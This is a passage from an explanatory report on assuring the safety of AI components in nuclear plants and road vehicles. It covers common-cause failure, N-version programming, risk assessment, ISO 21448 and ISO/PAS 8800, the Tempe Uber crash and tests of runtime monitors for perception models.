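| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

With two pumps, the probability that both fail is about 51 times higher than it would be if they failed independently. A third pump adds almost no protection, so the money is better spent making the pumps less alike.

Analysts estimate the β factor from operating records and engineering judgement, which are of little help in assessing a shared cause of failure that has never occurred. The factor is useful mainly because it stops analysts from multiplying small failure probabilities as if the components failed independently.

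For software faults, β can be close to 1, because identical programs given the same input will normally make the same mistake. If the site vehicle had two cameras side by side, both running the same detector, the second camera would protect against a cracked lens but hardly at all against the detector's failure to recognise a person.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed applying diversity to software by writing versions separately and taking a majority vote of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the experiment that Butler and Finelli later used to question whether such versions fail independently.

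Students at two American universities, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were not to discuss the work with one another. Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct answers for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson next ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

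Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. The students had not copied from each other, but they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

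Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. Their result refutes that hypothesis for these programs, but three versions with a vote can still be more reliable than one.

Some systems use two versions of a program but depend less on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, though not what, and a red signal is a safe response. The system misses an error only if both programs make it.

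The other objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made extra versions so cheap. Versions written by one model may well have more in common than those written by 27 students, so shared errors have become a more important concern.

### Approving software that nobody could fully analyse

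Sizewell B, in Suffolk, began operating in 1995. It was the first British nuclear power station to rely on software to shut down its reactor and start the emergency cooling. Its primary protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for reviewers to rule out every fault. The designers aimed for the system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed.

The inspectors, whose organisation later became part of ONR, wanted both evidence of how the developers had worked and independent checks of the finished product. Analysts who had not written the software used mathematical tools to compare it with its specification. Others confirmed that the machine code in the memory chips matched the source code. Testers also fed tens of thousands of simulated plant emergencies into the equipment and compared its responses with the expected ones. The target requires that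 many tests, and a test rig can run them because each simulated emergency is short.

Even so, the plant does not depend on the software alone. For the more frequent faults, it has a secondary protection system that uses magnetic components and no software. Suppose a fault occurs once a year and the primary system fails in one case out of 10,000. Without a second system, the fault would go unprotected about once in 10,000 years. If the second system fails in one of every 1,000 cases where the first has failed, the interval grows to ten million years. The figure of one in 1,000 is again a conditional probability, and the main reason to believe it is the second system's simple technology, which rules out software faults.

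In a joint statement in November 2009, the regulators of Britain, France and Finland raised a related problem with the EPR reactor. The systems that run the plant in normal operation and the safety systems that step in when something goes wrong were linked in so many complex ways that a failure might affect both. The regulators asked the manufacturer, Areva, and the companies that planned to operate the reactors to improve the design. For Britain, Areva added a hard-wired backup that works without computers.

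The three regulators could object because the manufacturer could not show that the two systems were independent. They did not have to identify a fault that would disable both. For unknown failures, the burden of proof is most useful when it falls on the manufacturer, because an inspector who had to name a failure first could never object to one that nobody had thought of.

### Calculating risk from an incomplete list

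Nuclear engineers also try to calculate the remaining risk. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, follow each through the possible successes and failures of the safety systems, and add up the results:

frequency of core damage = Σ (frequency of starting event × probability that protection fails, given that event)

The completeness problem is that a starting event missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, so an unknown accident counts the same as an impossible one.

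The first large assessment of reactor risk was the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It examined two plants and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. Critics objected to the comparison and to the confidence behind it. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. It also thought it impossible in principle to identify every accident sequence, so analysts could only try to show that the sequences they had left out added little risk.

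The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The accident partly vindicated the study, which had drawn attention to small leaks and human error.

By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five large ones had suffered a core melt: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison with the study's one in 20,000 is loose, because the study covered two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. Counting Fukushima as a single event lowers the rate to about one in 5,000. The two rates differ because the three Fukushima melts had a common cause, which an assessment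 of one reactor at a time would leave out.

Current American guidance distinguishes between omissions from a risk assessment that analysts know about and those they do not. Analysts can estimate an upper limit for the known omissions. To guard against the unknown ones, the NRC relies on defence in depth and safety margins, and it does not let a low calculated risk replace them. NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) is meant to help staff review risk assessments, including nontraditional ones. NRC (2026) also reissued a guide on the subject for another three-year trial, because staff want to resolve remaining technical issues on real applications. A draft report for the NRC's advisory committee gives high priority to checking whether defence in depth is adequate for failure modes that nobody has analysed.

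### What the regulators concluded about AI

CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) applies these principles to trained models. In this joint paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators sort uses of AI by how independently the system acts and how serious its failure would be:

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little or no human intervention |
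|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Most flexibility | Less time for people to correct errors, so the model needs careful maintenance |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | People must check outputs thoroughly before using them, for example in designing safety systems | The AI must work, or sturdier systems must make up for its failure |

The site vehicle belongs in the bottom right corner if the detector is the only thing protecting a person on the road, because nobody has time to check the detector's output before the vehicle has to brake. Other uses are harder to place. The regulators describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. A bad recommendation could affect the reactor indirectly, because it could make the turbine stop more often, and each stop may require the reactor's protection system to act.

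They prefer the simplest technology that can do a job, with "as few unknown failure types as possible". Where AI is worth using, they suggest pairing it with simple conventional equipment to keep unknown failures from causing harm. Limits on the AI's outputs can do this even if nobody knows how the AI might fail, provided every output within the limits is safe. They also accept that some uses may be very hard to justify, because the consequences of failure are too severe or no conventional system could take over. But they would tolerate some failures where the benefit is clear, such as when a robot spares workers a dose of radiation.

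The paper's statement that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" is too strong if taken literally. About 30,000 independent, failure-free encounters would support a limit on the site vehicle's failure rate, and ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference among its approaches to stronger reliability claims. But engineers have no accepted way to calculate the probability from the detector's design, or to apply a measured rate to new conditions or a retrained model, and a safety case would usually need those figures.

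Later documents still provide no way to calculate an AI system's failure probability. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, from September 2025, instead recommends testing, backup systems, limits on what the AI may do and isolation from safety-critical systems. The NRC's October 2024 review, summarised on its website, found its existing framework "generally sufficient" for AI, a finding about whether the rules can accommodate the technology.

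The consultancy Adelard extended the three regulators' grid for ONR in March 2026. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) adds the question of whether conventional equipment or a human would notice a failure. It leaves out how often failures occur because this may be hard to determine, especially for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. A companion study, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), explains why the approach used at Sizewell B would be harder to repeat. British policy still calls for excellent development and independent checks. But good development practice cannot reliably remove faults from a trained model, because nobody can trace how the developers' intentions led to the model's behaviour. The independent checks are often limited to testing the model from the outside.

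Regulators and companies in an international trial also concluded that explanations of an AI system's outputs were not enough where the stakes are high, and that defence in depth remains the foundation, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) does not think the systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency are ready for AI yet. But he sees a possible way to use AI alongside them if the safety claim rests on the conventional equipment and the plant stays safe when the AI is wrong.

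## How do car safety standards treat dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken?

The condenser valves at Fukushima's reactor 1 closed as their designers intended, and the reactor lost cooling it needed. Cars that rely on cameras and software can also cause harm when every part is working. The car industry covers this kind of harm in ISO 21448 and covers faults in ISO 26262. Both standards apply only to road vehicles in series production, so they do not cover the site vehicle, but its developers can borrow the methods.

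### Grading hazards that come from faults

Under ISO 26262, engineers work out how a malfunction could make the vehicle behave dangerously and grade each case on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and E4 means more than a tenth of its operating time. Controllability is how easily the driver or people nearby could avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten drivers would avoid the harm).

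The grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, describe as the car industry's equivalent of a SIL. If none of the grades is zero, adding them gives the level: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Some illustrative gradings:

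| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks at motorway speed | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Car brakes hard on the motorway for no reason | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Headlights go out on an unlit country road | S3 | E3 | C2 | ASIL B |
| Driver's seat slides back while parking | S1 | E4 | C1 | None |

As with SILs, a higher level brings stricter duties, but all of them serve to keep the vehicle working as specified. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that the older standard assumes the intended function is safe. On the site vehicle, a memory check would catch a corrupted parameter in the detector, but it would not help when the detector misses a crouching worker even though its parameters are unchanged since training.

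### Harm from equipment that works as built

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with functional insufficiencies, which can lie in the specification or in the technology. ISO gives the example of a cruise control whose incomplete specification lets the car follow too closely. A sensor whose range is too short is an insufficiency of the technology.

An insufficiency may do no harm for years until a triggering condition activates it. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. Engineers can improve the classifier or keep the system away from such signs. Triggering conditions can include foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a highway function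 in a city, where it fails to react to a stop sign.

### A missing requirement in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved an incomplete specification but no broken component. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a test car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

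Its sensors had picked her up 5.6 seconds earlier:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
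| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

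Uber's automated driving system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for another second. Uber had specified this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. For that case, Uber had specified a warning sound and a gentle slowdown instead of hard braking. Uber's design also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

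The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It also had enough time to stop the car. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still almost 50 metres away, and it needed roughly 42 metres to stop with the braking force and gradual build-up that Uber allowed. An analysis of faults would have covered a failed laser scanner, but not a person crossing between two crosswalks.

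The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The system also lacked a requirement it needed, so the crash is good evidence for analysing what a system should do as well as how it can break. It is weaker evidence about truly unknown triggers, because anyone who had watched the road for a day could have found this one. In a one-day count three months later, the city found 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road, although a nearby concert may have raised the number.

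### Four areas and a loop

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a worker crosses in daylight and the site vehicle brakes | Area 4: a worker crosses on stilts, which nobody has tried, and the vehicle would brake |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: low sun shines into the camera and the vehicle brakes late | Area 3: a scenario nobody has thought of, in which the vehicle would drive on |

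Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. For example, if a team eliminates fifty scenarios in which the car bumps into a traffic cone, area 2 becomes much smaller but safety improves only slightly.

The work goes round in a loop, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) traces through the clauses of the standard:

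1. Describe the function and the conditions in which it should work.
2. Identify the hazards and decide how much risk may remain.
3. Look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause those hazards.
4. If the risk is too high, improve the function or restrict its use, and update the description.
5. Test the known hazardous scenarios.
6. Explore, to find unknown ones.
7. Decide whether the evidence supports release.
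8. Keep watching in operation, and put new problems back into the loop.

One of the standard's methods for the third step is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) tried out on an autonomous vehicle. For each command a controller can give, engineers ask when it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong moment or end it too soon. By asking the last question about the site vehicle's brake, they would have listed "releases the brake too soon" as a failure mode. This is what happened in the accident where the detector drew one box around two workers and the vehicle set off again too early. The engineers could have listed the failure without imagining the shared box, but they would still have had to find its trigger.

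### The loop on the site vehicle

Suppose the developers ask when the brake command could come too late. One answer is when low sun blinds the camera on westbound trips, since part of the site's road runs east to west. They stage 200 approaches to a dummy in low sun, and the vehicle brakes late in 12 of them. They then fit a camera that is less affected by glare and stop running most westbound trips in the hour before sunset.

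The vehicle brakes in time in all 200 new approaches. By the rule of three, this only rules out a failure rate above 1.5 percent in low sun. But if the restriction leaves just one encounter in 1,000 in such light, low sun adds at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure rate, about a seventh of the site's limit of one in 10,000. The same tests might not have been enough without the restriction.

The developers do not find the next trigger through analysis. They let the vehicle drive its normal routes for ten months with a safety operator on board and an extra laser scanner on the roof, and they review every case where the scanner and the detector disagree. A gate beside the canteen has a life-size safety poster of a worker on it. The vehicle used to brake for the poster, so a programmer set the software to ignore people at that spot. One morning a worker comes out through the gate, the software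 ignores him too, and the operator has to brake.

Nobody had included the exception in the hazard analysis, because it was a fix for a nuisance. Uber added its one-second delay for a similar reason. Once the team knows about the gate, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. The team can then fix the problem with little work by taking down the poster, deleting the exception and searching the software for others like it. After new tests, the scenario can move to area 1.

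### From acceptable risk to test days

An acceptance criterion states how much risk may remain. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) lists four principles that ISO accepts as a basis for it. The criterion can require the new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, to prevent more harm than it causes, to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, or to keep risk small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. These principles can lead to very different limits on risk, and ISO leaves the choice to the developers.

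Developers usually cannot test a rate of injuries directly, so they convert it into a validation target, such as a number of days without hazardous behaviour. An example in an annex to the standard uses the formula

A = R × P(exposed) × P(not avoided) × P(severe)

A is the acceptable rate of harm and R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are the chance that the behaviour happens in a situation where someone could come to harm, that nobody then avoids the harm, and that the harm is as severe as the criterion specifies. After solving for R, the developers calculate the testing time τ for a confidence level α:

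τ = −ln(1 − α) / R

Suppose the nuclear site accepts one serious injury in 20,000 operating days, or about 55 years. A person in the vehicle's path is always exposed when it fails to brake, so the probability of exposure is 1. If nine out of ten people step aside in time and half of the collisions cause a serious injury, one failure in 20 causes a serious injury, and the vehicle can be allowed to fail once in 1,000 days. At ten encounters a day, this is the same limit as before, one failure in 10,000 encounters, which again takes 8.2 failure-free years to show with 95 percent confidence.

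Putze and colleagues object that the probabilities in such a calculation depend on the system itself. On the nuclear site, workers who get used to a vehicle that always brakes may stop watching for it. If only half of them step aside in time, the vehicle can be allowed to fail only once in 5,000 days, and the test takes 41 years. The annex assumes that developers know these probabilities from field data.

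The formula also handles only one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury. Putze and colleagues replace it with a sum over every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B, T) × P(harm given E, B, T)

This calculation is better, but it requires assuming that harm arises only from combinations on the list, so it has the same completeness problem as a probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor.

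### Releasing a system with unknown scenarios left

ISO allows release even if area 3 is not empty. Developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly, show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, and show that the total risk meets the acceptance criteria. ISO adds that no known scenario may put particular road users at unreasonable risk, which protects people whose risk an average would hide. If wheelchair users accounted for one encounter in 20,000, the site vehicle could fail in every one of those encounters and still meet its limit of one failure in 10,000.

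A standard can set an upper limit on the risk from unknown scenarios, even though it cannot require people to find what nobody knows. Developers can meet or fail this requirement without naming any of those scenarios.

Calculating that limit is the harder problem. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a systematic review, notes that ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. The review also concludes that the techniques then available for generating test scenarios did not meet the standard's requirements, which include covering the whole operational design domain (the conditions in which the system should work) and helping to shrink the hazardous areas.

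Methods that quantify the risk mostly estimate the known part of it. Putze and colleagues describe one by de Gelder and others, who multiplied the expected exposure, severity and controllability for each class of scenario. They took exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a set route and the other two values from simulations. Their simulations included two triggering conditions but not how often those conditions occur. The result can help engineers compare scenarios, but it does not account for triggers that were not simulated.

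Direct testing does cover unknown triggers, but it takes as much testing as earlier sections described. In the ten months of exploration, the site vehicle had about 3,000 encounters and one unforeseen failure, at the gate. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate of such failures could have been as high as one in 630 encounters, about sixteen times the limit. The exploration was therefore far too short to show that few other dangerous triggers remained. Removing the poster changes the system, so the count of encounters starts again.

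The objection is therefore strongest against how companies can apply the standard. According to Putze and colleagues, none of its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions or test strategy requires anyone to quantify risk, so a company can judge all of it without numbers. The initial assessment also omits the exposure grade and records only whether severity and controllability are zero, which the critics consider a step back from ISO 26262. A company with very little evidence might satisfy a lenient assessor by writing "extensive exploration found no further hazards".

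Monitoring after release provides a later check, which includes comparing the residual risk developers estimated at release with what happens on the road, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes. Problems in service also prompted Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes. Monitoring comes too late to protect the first person who encounters a trigger, so it suits hazards that are likely to cause near misses before injuries.

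### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained models

ISO 21448 mentions machine learning as a typical source of insufficiencies but gives little detail. In December 2024, ISO published a specification on the subject, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour that results from AI components. The causes include hardware faults and development mistakes, but also "output insufficiencies", where the model computes exactly what its parameters specify and the answer is still not good enough.

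In All About Industries in December 2025, Ricardo Camacho of the software company Parasoft compares an insufficiency to an undamaged map that is missing a road. When the site vehicle's detector misses a person, engineers therefore ask which conditions caused the miss, how common they are, and whether better data, another sensor or a restriction would deal with them.

The data become part of the specification, so developers have to manage them as carefully as software, with version control and a record of which requirement each part of the dataset serves. Suppose the site's developers want images of people in six postures, eight kinds of clothing, five distances, five kinds of light and four kinds of weather. That makes 4,800 combinations. If 300 of them have no images, the team knows what to collect next. But a table of these combinations reveals gaps only along the dimensions somebody chose,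 so it would not show whether the dataset includes images of a person in front of a poster.

The AI safety lifecycle links this work to the rest of the vehicle. Developers derive requirements for the model from the vehicle's safety requirements, then choose an architecture, prepare the data, and train and test the model. They analyse the errors that remain and return to an earlier step if necessary. Monitoring and controlled updates continue after release. The evidence from these steps goes into an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI component. This argument needs more than a test score, because a model with 99.9 percent accuracy could make scattered errors on single images or completely fail to recognise one group of people.

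ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a structure but leaves most of the judgement to them. ISO states that the document does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most camera-based detectors use. The structure should make an assurance argument easier to check, but two competent teams could still reach different conclusions about the same detector.

### Standards in revision

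All three documents are changing. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of ISO 26262's part on supporting processes, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, began on 14 October 2026, as did the ballot on the guidelines in Part 10. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL listed AI among the topics for the new edition and expected its release in 2027. The drafts still exclude a system's nominal performance, so the division of labour with ISO 21448 will probably remain. The revision of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. Experts began studying a working draft in July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since February.

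A new international project is meant to supply the missing numbers. Experts from China and the United States lead it jointly, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere, according to a September report for Chinese state radio (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*). Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, gave a central figure for automated driving of at most one failure in 10,000 hours of operation. The project would divide this allowance among AI subsystems and driving scenarios.

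How strict a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours would be depends on what counts as a failure. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers 250,000 miles in that time. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about one injury crash over that distance, so if only injury crashes counted, the car would only have to match them. If every misclassified image counted, and the camera took ten images a second, the detector could misclassify only one image in 360 million, which no current detector comes close to achieving.

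Dividing the allowance also makes it harder to check. If a hundred cars each drive ten hours a day, a month without a failure is enough to confirm the overall figure with 95 percent confidence. If one subsystem may use only a hundredth of the allowance, the same fleet needs about eight years without a failure of that subsystem to confirm its share.

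## How can an AI system fail safely when its errors are hard to recognise?

A leaking brake hose lowers the pressure and turns on a warning light, but the site vehicle's detector gives no reliable sign of its own errors. When it misses a person, it reports an empty road, the same output it correctly gives for most of the day. The developers therefore have to make the vehicle safe with the equipment and rules around the detector.

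### Three claims about the whole system

In its March 2026 study for ONR, Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component by itself. The safety case therefore has to make one of three claims about the wider system, or combine them:

| Claim | Example | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's failure does no harm | A model sets a building's temperature within fixed limits | Every possible output is safe |
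| Other components stop the harm | A laser scanner brakes when the detector misses someone | The other components notice in time, respond safely and do not fail together with the AI |
| The AI removes more risk than it adds | A driverless vehicle spares drivers a dose of radiation | The size of both risks, and that no reasonable alternative is safer |

The most convincing claim is that the model's failures are harmless. If a model sets a temperature, every value between 15 and 25 degrees is safe, and a simple limiter blocks the rest, no error by the model can do damage. If the model controls several settings, the developers have to show that every combination is safe, so the claim suits only simple outputs. Adelard adds that a random number generator behind the same limiter would be just as safe, so the developers still have to show that the model is useful. They also have to look for indirect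 effects. A model that summarises maintenance logs has no connection to the brakes, but a technician who trusts a bad summary may leave worn pads in place.

Waymo's crash record on city streets is good evidence that an AI system can remove more risk than it adds. On a nuclear site, the developers of a driverless vehicle might start by comparing radiation doses. Suppose a driver receives 10 microsieverts on each trip through a contaminated yard, and a driverless vehicle breaks down there once in 50 trips. If recovering it exposes two workers to 100 microsieverts each, automation reduces the total dose over those 50 trips from 500 microsieverts to 200. If the vehicle breaks down once in 20 trips, automation does not reduce the total dose. The developers would also have to add the risk of collisions and compare the result with simpler measures, such as a shielded cab.

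The main claim for the site vehicle's detector has to be that other components will stop its errors from causing harm. This is also the hardest claim to support, because it depends on detecting errors that the model itself does not detect.

### What a monitor can notice

A monitor is a separate component that watches an AI component and triggers the fallback, the action the system takes to reach a safer state. Adelard describes the monitor's task in terms of three regions. The system causes no harm in the safe region and does its job in the effective region. The third region, the operational envelope, covers the conditions in which people plan to use the system, and it should lie inside the other two. A vehicle that never leaves its garage is safe but does not do its job, and one that makes every delivery is still unsafe if it cannot detect crouching people.

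The monitor has to detect when the system is about to leave its safe or effective region, while there is still time to act. A conventional machine often has clear limits, such as a maximum load, but a trained model's effective region can contain gaps where an ordinary-looking image produces a wrong answer.

An environment monitor checks whether the system is still in the conditions it was designed for. The site vehicle could have a light meter, a rain sensor and a satellite receiver that stops it from leaving its approved roads. These would detect dusk, heavy rain and a wrong turn, but not a worker in white overalls in front of a white wall at noon. Where a condition is hard to measure, Adelard suggests changing the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps so that the light is always good enough.

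Some environment monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs by comparing each new image with the training data. They are attractive against unknown triggers because they can react to conditions that nobody listed. However, they learn what is normal from the same incomplete data as the detector. Adelard advises against relying on them heavily.

A health monitor checks the model's internal state, often its confidence score. It can catch a detector's uncertainty between "person" and "post", but it misses confident errors. Adelard warns against treating such a score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. When a detector reports 99 percent confidence, it may be wrong far more often than once in 100 images.

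A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against rules. It can flag a person who disappears between two images, or a box around a person that is three metres wide, but not a wrong answer that looks plausible. Even so, a good rule can prevent harm from a failure that nobody anticipated. For example, a rule could require the site vehicle, once it has stopped for a person, to stay still until a laser scanner shows three metres of clear road. That rule would have prevented the accident with the two workers in one box.

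### How well monitors work in tests

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One compared the aircraft's position and angle with the approved approach. Another compared the image's brightness, saturation, edges and randomness with those of the training images. The last compared the model's internal activity with patterns from correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. The results per 1,000 images were:

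| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Similarity to training images | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Internal activity | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 408 out of 1,000 images to do so. Rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82 errors. The similarity monitor caught 41 errors, hardly more than the 39 that random rejection would have caught. The monitor of internal activity caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

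Both monitors were then tested on damaged images. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 816 of 1,000 images. The similarity monitor rejected all of them, while the monitor of internal activity caught only 47 errors. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the model was wrong on 386 images, and the similarity monitor caught only 60 of those errors. Neither monitor was reliable across all kinds of damage.

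An image's similarity to the training data is a poor guide to whether a detector will work on it, because detectors often fail on familiar images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three out-of-distribution methods on everyday photographs in which a common detector found 64.3 percent of the people. After each method rejected the photographs it rated as unsafe, the detector still found only 65.1 to 65.5 percent of the people in the remaining photographs.

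The researchers then trained a monitor to predict missed people. It compares the detector's internal activity with a second, general-purpose vision model's description of the same image. When set to reject 5 percent of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone, the monitor raised the share of people found in accepted photographs to 84.5 percent. It had an advantage over the three other methods because it learned from labelled failures, while they used only successes. On unfamiliar images such as cartoons, sketches and photographs in bad weather, the average rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for unfamiliar images too, but its results contradict this. Training on past failures seems to help most with more failures of the same kind.

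Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a behaviour monitor in a driving simulator. The monitor checked that the detector identified any pedestrian within 30 metres with more than 80 percent confidence in at least 90 percent of images. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, low sun blinded the camera, and the monitor flagged that a pedestrian it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent.

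This result is much better than that of the runway monitors, but Yang and Wang judged the detector by almost the same rule that the monitor enforced. In both missed cases, the detector had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a "statue". A monitor on the road could not apply that rule without first recognising that the "statue" was a person.

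False alarms also limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If the site vehicle's monitor wrongly rejected 5 percent of images and the camera took ten a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The developers could require several alarms in a row before the vehicle brakes, but that would make it brake later, as Uber's one-second delay did.

### When two sensors miss the same person

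The site vehicle's best protection may be a laser scanner that triggers the brakes for any solid object in the vehicle's path, without identifying whether it is a person. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters, which is a tenth of the target rate of one in 10,000.

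But a person who is hard for one sensor may be hard for the other. If the scanner also misses a fifth of the people whom the detector misses, the probability that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/5 = 2/10,000

That is twice the limit, even though neither sensor has become worse on its own. Meeting the target requires the scanner to miss at most one in ten of the people the detector misses.

Showing this with 95 percent confidence requires testing the scanner on 29 people the detector missed, and the scanner must catch all of them. If the detector misses one person per 1,000 encounters, collecting these cases takes about 29,000 encounters, almost as many as testing both sensors together. The developers could collect the 29 cases in a day by staging situations in which they know the detector struggles, but those cases would not represent the triggers they don't know about.

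An overlap of a fifth between two detectors' misses is realistic. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a laser detector separately on the same street scenes. Within ten metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7 percent of objects and the laser detector missed 15.6 percent. The two detectors missed the same 5.2 percent of objects, compared with the 2.9 percent expected if their misses were independent. The laser detector therefore missed 28 percent of the objects that the camera detector missed.

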